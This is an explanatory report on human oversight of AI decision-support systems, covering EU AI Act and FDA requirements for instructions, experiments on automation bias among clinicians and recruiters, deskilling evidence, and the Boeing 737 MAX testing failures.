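Averages can also hide the kinds of case in which a system fails. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients have a rare implant that distorts their scans, and that the system is right about only 5 of them while physicians are right about 30. Physicians who overrode the system only for these patients would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 830 to 855, despite being far less accurate than the system overall. The provider would have to find this weakness and tell users about it, and users would have to recognise these patients, which a test could check.

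Users may also have information that is not in the record the system reads. A nurse may notice that a blood sample carries another patient's name, or hear from a patient that she stopped taking a drug last month. Other kinds of oversight require no diagnostic skill. Someone who could never diagnose a rare disease can still see that the software has given the last 20 patients the same diagnosis, and stop it.

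A person persuaded by the argument from ability would probably accept restricted overrides if evidence from operation showed that the system remained more accurate than its users. A hospital could let doctors overrule the system freely where it has a known weakness or they have new information, and require a second doctor's agreement in all other cases. Article 14 of the AI Act would make it difficult to remove overseers altogether. According to Park, Microsoft has begun a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers would need to compare accuracy when such a system works alone, when doctors can overrule it freely, and when their overrides are restricted to find out whether doctors should be free to overrule it.

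## How test findings become operating guidelines, and whether users follow them

When a user test reveals a problem, the provider can change the product or write an instruction about it. The instruction is usually much cheaper, but it makes the system safer only if users follow it. Experiments so far give considerable support to sceptics who doubt that users do, yet anyone who accepts a complete manual as evidence of safe use has to assume it.

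### Why instructions come last

Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, ranks risk controls. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it can't eliminate, it must add protective measures where appropriate. It must also supply the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train deployers. Read literally, Article 9 doesn't let a provider choose an instruction over a feasible design change just because the instruction costs less. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, uses the same order, and the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices refers manufacturers to that standard.

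An instruction is the weakest control because it works only if the user receives it, reads it, understands it, remembers it and acts on it in time. A connector that fits only the correct port depends on none of these steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the instruction works in 59% of cases. If only half of users read it, the figure falls to 33%.

An instruction is still legitimate when no design change can remove the risk, or when safe use depends on something only the deployer controls. The company that sells the hospital alert can't stop its model from missing some patients, and it doesn't decide how often each ward checks its patients. An instruction is also a reasonable addition to a stronger control, but it is hard to defend if a week's work on the screen would have removed the problem.

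Article 14 doesn't repeat Article 9's order. According to the European Commission's text, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore try to put nearly all of its oversight measures in the manual, although Article 9's order presumably still applies, since oversight measures are also risk controls.

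### From a misread label to an instruction

In the invented test of the hospital alert, three of 15 nurses took "No alert" to mean that the patient was safe, and two of them skipped a check. The easiest response, bolding the warning on page 14 of the instructions, would probably change nothing because none of the nurses had opened the instructions.

Suppose the company follows Article 9's order instead. It removes the words "No alert" and shows the time of each patient's next check, such as "Check due 02:00", with or without an alert. It also adds a reminder that sounds when a check is ten minutes late, because another nurse had nearly missed one after a phone call. The software still misses about one in five patients who deteriorate, and no change to the screen can fix that. The company therefore needs to instruct nurses on what to do for patients without an alert.

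Fifteen new nurses then repeat the simulated night shift. All of them carry out the check on bed 4, and in the interviews none says that a patient without an alert is safe. However, one nurse notices the rising breathing rate and waits for the software to confirm it before calling a doctor. The company adds a line beside the vital signs and tests again with another 15 nurses. Its records could look like this:

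| Risk | Task | Finding | Change or wording | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks a patient whose decline the software has missed | Carry out a due check on a patient without an alert | 3 of 15 misread "No alert", and 2 of them skipped the check | "Check due 02:00" in place of "No alert" | 0 of 15 misread the list or skipped the check |
| The same | The same | 1 of 15 nearly missed the check after a phone call | Reminder when a check is ten minutes late | 2 of 15 were late, and both went back after the reminder |
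| A doctor hears too late about a patient who is getting worse | Call a doctor about a patient without an alert | 1 of 15 waited for an alert (first retest) | "Worried? Call the doctor. Do not wait for an alert." | 0 of 15 waited (second retest) |

A reviewer can use this table to check that the company acted on every finding, and to spot instructions that aren't based on any risk or finding, which may be there mainly to protect the company.

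The retests are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that three of the 30 nurses across the original test and the first retest would have misread whichever screen they saw. Chance alone would have put all three in the original test, and none in the retest, about 11% of the time. The better reason to trust the new screen is that it no longer contains the misleading words.

The wording of the remaining instruction matters too. A vague version might read:

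> The system supports but does not replace clinical judgement. Users should remain vigilant and must not rely solely on its output.

A usable version might read:

> The software misses about 1 in 5 patients who deteriorate. Do every check on time, including for patients without an alert. If a patient worries you, call the ward doctor at once, even if there has been no alert.

A nurse can follow the usable version of the guideline, and an observer can score whether the nurse did, but not whether the nurse "remained vigilant". The vague version is more useful to the company's lawyers, who could argue after almost any accident that the nurse had relied too much on the output.

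Rewriting an instruction may also create a need for new evidence, since new wording can confuse people as easily as a change to the interface can. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the agency's decision chart for modified devices covers changes to training or labelling as well as to the interface.

### What the instructions must contain

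Article 13 sets the minimum contents of the instructions for use. The table follows the European Commission's text, with invented entries for the hospital alert.

| Required content | Entry for the hospital alert |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | Company name, address and 24-hour phone number |
| Intended purpose | Warns nurses that an adult on a general ward may deteriorate within 12 hours |
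| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Misses about 20% of deteriorating patients at the standard threshold, and more if vital signs are over four hours old |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks | Staff may treat the lack of an alert as a reason to skip checks or discharge a patient |
| Where applicable, how the system can help explain its output | Shows the three measurements that contributed most to an alert |
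| When appropriate, performance for particular groups | Misses about 30% of deteriorating patients who are on dialysis |
| When appropriate, specifications for input data | Needs pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and a blood test from the past 24 hours |
| Where applicable, information for interpreting and using the output | An alert means a high risk of deterioration, and does not identify the cause |
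| Changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | Yearly retraining within stated limits on accuracy |
| Human oversight measures | The nurse in charge reviews the patient list at the start of each shift |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Five years, with a weekly test of the link to the laboratory |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | How to export the record of alerts and responses |

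The qualifiers leave the provider some choice about how much to disclose. Schnitzer and colleagues classed most of Article 13 as documentation and found only two requirements in it that directly address AI-specific risks. These concern foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and limitations that could contribute to misuse or over-reliance. Both are directly relevant to what a nurse should do with the alert.

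A nurse at a bedside needs far less than the full list but needs it immediately. The company could put the essentials on a card or on the screen itself:

- When not to rely on the software: the patient is on dialysis, or the latest vital signs are over four hours old.
- How to override it: press "Dismiss", choose a reason, and carry on with the usual checks.
- How to stop it: ask the nurse in charge to switch off alerts for the ward, then check every patient hourly until they are back on.
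- Whom to tell: the ward doctor about a patient, and the IT desk about a fault.

Article 13 doesn't list these four items, although some would fall under oversight measures. The instruction for stopping the software has to include what happens next, because switching off the alerts doesn't by itself make a ward safe if it has come to depend on them.

The FDA's draft asks for more information about the model than Article 13 does. It recommends that the labelling state that the device uses AI, explain how, give the intended degree of automation, and describe the data behind the model and its validation. It also recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups. The draft suggests mentioning limitations too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may want to know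 this when the model suggests that diagnosis.

Some of this advice is practical. A hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field called "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other the sex that patients report, so the labelling may need to define the term. If a hospital can adjust the alert threshold, the labelling should describe performance at each setting and explain how users can tell which setting is active. The instruction about missed patients also depends on the threshold. If a hospital raises it to reduce false alarms and the software then misses 35% of deteriorating patients, a printed card that still gives the figure as 1 in 5 would be dangerously wrong, so the software should probably display the figure for the current setting.

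The FDA also wants users to have information "at the right time and in the right location" and at a suitable reading level. It suggests, but does not require, a model card, which is a short structured summary of a model's purpose, users and supporting evidence. A model card would suit the committee that buys the software better than the nurse who responds to it.

### Whether people read the instructions

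Article 13 asks for instructions that are both complete and concise, which is difficult because each addition makes people more likely to skip them. Xia, Opie and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals*, studied how people with relevant expertise used the instructions for an experimental liver support machine. Of the six participants, five read the instructions and watched videos of the assembly, voicing their thoughts as they went, and four assembled the machine, which took about two hours.

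Three of the four participants often did a step from memory of similar machines and only afterwards found the detailed instructions for it. They skimmed or skipped text that seemed obvious, and sometimes made errors or missed other steps as a result. One closed all the clamps on the tubing because their institution did so with dialysis machines, although the instructions didn't recommend it. The researchers were in the room and had asked everyone to follow the instructions as they naturally would, so people working unobserved may well skip more.

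People's opinions of the instructions did not reliably predict how they used them. Those who only read the detailed explanation of how to join two standard connectors generally appreciated it, but those who had to make the connection mostly found it unnecessary, and one kept restarting the connection to check it against the text. Participants suggested moving such detail to a separate section with clear page references. Three people worked mainly from the pictures and used the text to double-check.

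The study was tiny and concerned assembly, and it is much easier to draw which tube goes where than how far to trust a risk score. But participants said in interviews that they regarded a manual as something to learn from and then put aside, which probably applies to AI too. If nurses memorise that the alert misses one patient in five, they may not notice when an update changes the figure.

On-screen warnings are harder to avoid, but people may stop noticing them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, suggests that repetition may cause this, and that some users may trust the system more because they read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Both are plausible hypotheses more than established effects.

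### Whether warnings change what people do

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into two main groups. The first encourages users to consider the evidence for themselves, and the second helps them understand the system and its reliability. Accuracy warnings belong to the second group, as do most of the contents that Article 13 requires.

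*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave recommendations for 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

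| Experiment | What participants received | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | AI, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| | AI, told that 80% of its advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| | AI, told that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI, general warning of errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
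| | AI, the same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments support warnings. In the first, people told that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer errors than people given no accuracy figure, although the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. People told that 80% was correct fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. A provider that has to state accuracy anyway could therefore give it as an error rate with no extra effort.

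In the third experiment, the same general warning that had worked in the second made no significant difference when the AI was on. The AI raised the error rate from 4% to 35%, and the warning reduced it by only three percentage points. If the two experiments are combined, the error rate with the AI on is about 32% without the warning and 24% with it. The warning would then remove less than a third of the errors that the AI seems to have caused.

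After the AI was turned off, warned participants in the third experiment no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while unwarned participants still did. The warning may therefore do more to keep people from learning to repeat the AI's mistakes than to keep them from accepting those mistakes at the time. If so, it would be of limited help to a hospital that wants its pharmacists to catch wrong doses while they are using the AI.

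Knowing that the AI made errors wasn't enough for participants to resist them. In the first experiment, participants who were given no accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. That was closer to the true rate of 17% than the estimate of either group that was given a figure, yet they made the most errors on the samples that the AI got wrong.

None of these people were clinicians, the task was easy, and each session in the online experiments lasted about 15 minutes. Clinicians know more but are busier, so they might do better or worse. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

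A warning can also change behaviour without improving it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions on 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, another saw the uncertain parts of the AI's answer highlighted, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it. In the estimation task, fewer people adopted the AI's number outright when they saw the disclaimer or the highlighting.

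*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes that trial as the most direct evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. It also concludes that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on all advice without helping people tell good from bad. In signal detection terms, such a measure would shift the threshold for challenging an output but not change sensitivity. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* itself cautions that its results may not apply to other tasks.

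### Explanations and training

Explanations have had mixed results at best, though they appeal to providers because a user who understands an output should be able to judge it. Vicente and Matute note that in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which help from a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate at diagnosing patients from written cases, and explanations did not fully offset the loss.

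The content of the explanation seems to matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, probably because a source or a contradiction gives the user something to check, whereas a fluent explanation mainly makes the answer more persuasive. For the hospital alert, showing the breathing rate and when a nurse last measured it would probably help more than a paragraph on how the model works.

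Training has had less direct testing. Professional experience helps somewhat, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also receive training in AI literacy. But a larger average benefit doesn't show that trained doctors accept fewer wrong outputs, since they might make better use of the right ones.

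The sepsis review recommends more active training, in which clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's advice, practise on simulated cases where the advice is deliberately wrong, and pause when it conflicts with what they find at the bedside. This seems more promising than a slide about automation bias, because trainees practise what they will have to do. The review only recommends this training, so a provider that relies on it should test whether it works.

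These studies are a strong argument against using a general warning as the main control for a serious risk. They provide less evidence about specific instructions. Vicente and Matute warned people that AI can be wrong but didn't tell them what to do about it. The usable instruction for the hospital alert is to carry out every check on time, which nurses can do without judging the software, so it may well work better than a warning.

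### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 nevertheless relies on awareness. Systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the Act doesn't expressly require that the bias become less common. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier say that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify and do no more than add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual.

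Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In their view, this requirement loses its meaning if nobody assesses whether the awareness measures work. Their argument is persuasive, but a court could decide otherwise, since legislators could have written "reduce" instead of "remain aware".

The duty also falls on providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. They design the interface and write the instructions, but deployers control workload, staffing and much of the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, which requires deployers to choose competent and trained overseers, should be read as covering awareness of the bias too. Even that might not be enough, because some measures may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as halving the number of doses each hospital pharmacist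 has to check.

Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias. A pharmacist who approves the wrong dose may have misread the chart or never learned the correct dose. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting them in an experiment after an accident would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of oversight, including the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If a log shows 400 approvals in an hour, the overseer spent an average of nine seconds on each. A dated record of findings, changes and retests would give a provider better evidence than a paragraph in a manual.

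Naming only this bias could also lead providers to design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs, including correct ones. The extra errors would hurt the deployer and could harm patients or applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may accept these errors to keep decisions in human hands. A test of the guidelines should still count wrongly rejected outputs.

Even when the instructions give precise figures, overseers can't always tell from them what to do. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers its output fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test by one candidate. The overseer still has to apply discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on such ratios.

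Data protection law depends less on what overseers know. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the automated score had been decisive for the loan decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. A bank could therefore train its staff about automation bias and still break the rules on automated decisions if the staff merely follow the score.

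Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards, the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance, to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the "gold standard", but they expect little support for requiring this of every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Such a checklist would need regular revision. For example, someone who had seen only Vicente and Matute's second experiment would probably have listed a general warning as a remedy, but their third experiment would have cast doubt on that choice.

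### Testing the guidelines themselves

A provider can test guidelines much as it tests a screen. For the hospital alert, it could give nurses four kinds of task:

1. Find: look up what to do when the latest vital signs are five hours old, while someone times the search.
2. Understand: explain in their own words what "misses about 1 in 5" means.
3. Apply: care for a simulated patient whom the software has missed.
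4. Remember: repeat the simulation six weeks later with no refresher.

Testing whether users understand instructions and labels can require few resources. *Field Experiences with Handheld Diagnostic Devices to Triage Children under Five* reports on devices that a hospital in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used for children with severe fever. The researchers used an online tool to estimate how much education readers of the instructions would need, and asked seven users to write down the meaning of 20 labels. A readability score can't replace asking people, because a label such as "No alert" can be easy to read and still mislead.

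To find out whether the guidelines reduce errors, the provider needs to compare nurses who have them with nurses who don't. It could randomly assign nurses to the old or new patient list and give the usable instruction to only half of each group. The results would show how much the instruction helps with each list. The provider should count needless calls to doctors as well as missed checks, since an instruction that makes nurses call about every patient isn't a success.

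Such trials have to be larger than a validation test. If 20% of nurses skip a check without the instruction and 10% skip it with the instruction, a trial needs about 200 nurses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a design change reduces the rate from 20% to 2%, about 47 per group are enough. Few companies could afford the larger trial for every product, but many products need similar instructions, so companies or public funders could share the cost of testing the common ones.

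Trials would do much to settle the dispute if they used working professionals, left several weeks between training and testing, and had the AI make errors about as rarely as it does in practice. If people with the guidelines caught clearly more errors without rejecting many more correct outputs, a provider could fairly claim that its guidelines lower the risk. If the guidelines changed only what people said about the system, the provider would still have to give users the information but should not count it as a reduction in risk. The results may differ between instructions. A rule that two people must confirm every match could change behaviour even if a warning about automation bias does not.

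## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour at work

In the last retest of the hospital alert, none of the 15 nurses waited for the software before calling a doctor. The company needs separate evidence to conclude that nurses will behave the same way on an ordinary night shift, when they have twice as many patients and nobody is taking notes. The test and the shift may have only the screen in common.

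### How a test differs from a shift

Some differences make people perform better in the test than they would at work. Nurses who know that someone is watching will probably check more carefully. They have only six patients to look after, and the session is too short for them to get tired or to get used to software that is nearly always right. Other differences make people perform worse. The software is new to them, and a mistake harms only a mannequin, so some may try less hard than they would with a real patient.

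People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so how often the AI errs in the test also matters. Introducing AI can also change what people see at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if AI sorts mammograms by expected cancer risk, some reading lists will contain far more cancers than usual. Radiologists may then shift their threshold for flagging a scan without noticing.

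Finally, the provider may retrain the model after the test, or the hospital may cut its night staff. Nobody knows how large most of these effects are, so a provider can't correct for them by subtracting a standard margin from its results.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is one of the clearest experiments on over-reliance. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

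| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The table also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than the rate for systems in clinical use.

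Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If very experienced radiologists reacted to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, they would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly when 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 82% when 2% were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when the AI is wrong than of how well radiologists perform with AI in general. The figures for wrong suggestions could still be too optimistic, because radiologists at work may have seen thousands of correct suggestions before a wrong one, rather than the ten in the experiment.

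Experience protected people more in another study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but a provider who tested only senior staff could miss a problem that affects junior staff.

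An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark something, as the hospital alert did with the patient in bed 4. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers' median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This study also included unusually many AI errors.

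*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which physicians could choose whether to consult the AI. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of the six cases.

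Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so making advice optional doesn't keep people from relying on it.

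The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. It also had no group without AI. Half of the cases contained a serious error, which should have given attentive physicians more reason for suspicion than usual. But they couldn't check the advice against their own examination findings, as they could with a real patient.

A follow-up study shows how an artificial error rate can make a remedy look more effective than it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases again contained errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored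 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Suppose such a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a test where half the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. At work, if only 2% of recommendations are wrong, that share falls to 14%, and physicians could well learn to ignore the light. The trial shows that the cues can help when errors are common, but a provider would need to test them again with rarer errors.

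The tasks are also simpler than most clinical work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than real-time consultations. For some jobs there is no direct evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no experiment that deliberately gave sonographers wrong AI suggestions while they were scanning.

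### Recruiters and lenders given biased advice

People may reject much of an AI system's advice and still end up with some of its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 decisions, choosing which of two applicants to hire or lend to. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

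The applicants were 528 people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed, and they paid each professional according to the results of an applicant that professional had chosen. About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI model that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that did not. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used these models that relying on the advice could lead to discrimination.

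This warning did not make people more cautious, since they followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

The advice still changed who was successful. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI put women at a disadvantage. The generic AI also put Italians at a disadvantage, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

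Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. That describes how often they followed the advice, but a slight influence in the same direction on every choice can still produce discrimination. A provider that measured only how often recruiters accept recommendations might have concluded that they used plenty of independent judgement. It would have had to compare outcomes for men and women across many decisions to find the bias.

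The participants did this kind of work for a living, which makes the study more relevant than one with students. But they never met the applicants, and they earned only about €4 to €6 on average. More importantly, they weren't working for an employer during the experiment. In interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their company's perspective and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Results at a bank might therefore be better than in the experiment if it checks its lending for discrimination, or worse if it rewards staff only for profitable loans.

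It will be difficult to find out whether recruiters behave at work as they do in tests. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Aylin Caliskan, senior author on a University of Washington hiring experiment with simulated AI, as saying that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy. Evidence about recruiters may therefore keep coming mainly from experiments.

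### Evidence from real patients

Breast screening is one of the few areas with strong evidence from real work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the readers may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

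The Swedish trial's results are compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, although the experiment alone might have led someone to expect AI to make screening worse. A real system that is usually right can help overall even if radiologists accept many of its mistakes. But we can't tell from the trial's figures how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. A hospital therefore couldn't use those figures to predict how many mistakes its own radiologists would catch if an update made the AI less accurate.

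*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked more directly for signs of over-reliance in real care by comparing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

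If the chatbot usually wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes are weak evidence of how they used it, because the notes would look the same whether the doctors copied it or thought for themselves. We can tell copying from agreement only in cases where the chatbot was wrong. Such cases may be rare in real care, and someone has to identify them afterwards.

### Detection rates after months with AI

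*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that working with AI may also change how well people perform without it. The study examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The 19 endoscopists had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

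The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher share means better cancer prevention.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| About three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

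Endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused some or all of the decline. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may have been busier, or these patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument,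 which is when they do much of their searching.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, likewise cautions against concluding that AI alone caused a loss of skill, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). His caution has some support, because detection was lower than before the AI was introduced even when endoscopists had its help, although this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower detection both with and without the AI. Over-reliance could do the same if endoscopists also searched less carefully with the AI on.

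The design can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort either. An endoscopist who had forgotten how to spot adenomas would need retraining, but one who looked less carefully might recover within a day. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the consequences for patients are uncertain.

Even so, the study points to a problem with comparing people with and without AI once they are used to it. In the months after the AI arrived, detection was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, so it appeared to raise detection by about 3 percentage points. But detection with AI was about 3 points lower than it had been before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the endoscopists in the comparison group had already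 got used to it. A provider should therefore measure how well people work without the system before any of them start using it.

### The alerts missing from the 737 MAX tests

The most serious documented mismatch between a test and real work in this field comes from aviation. It involved conventional automation, not AI, but an AI provider could make the same mistake. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed soon after take-off, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the failure involved.

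The aircraft had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On both flights, one of the two sensors gave a false high reading.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly, and had asked pilots to assess the danger in a simulator. It simulated the failure by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots felt the control column get heavier, saw a wheel in the cockpit turn and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a failure, act immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. Guidance from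 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

In flight, the false sensor reading activated MCAS. It also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing hadn't simulated the sensor failure, so the pilots in its tests faced none of these warnings.

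Three crews faced this failure and responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim. When they turned it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off for good and completed the flight. On the next flight, flight 610, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling on the column. They later seem to have switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

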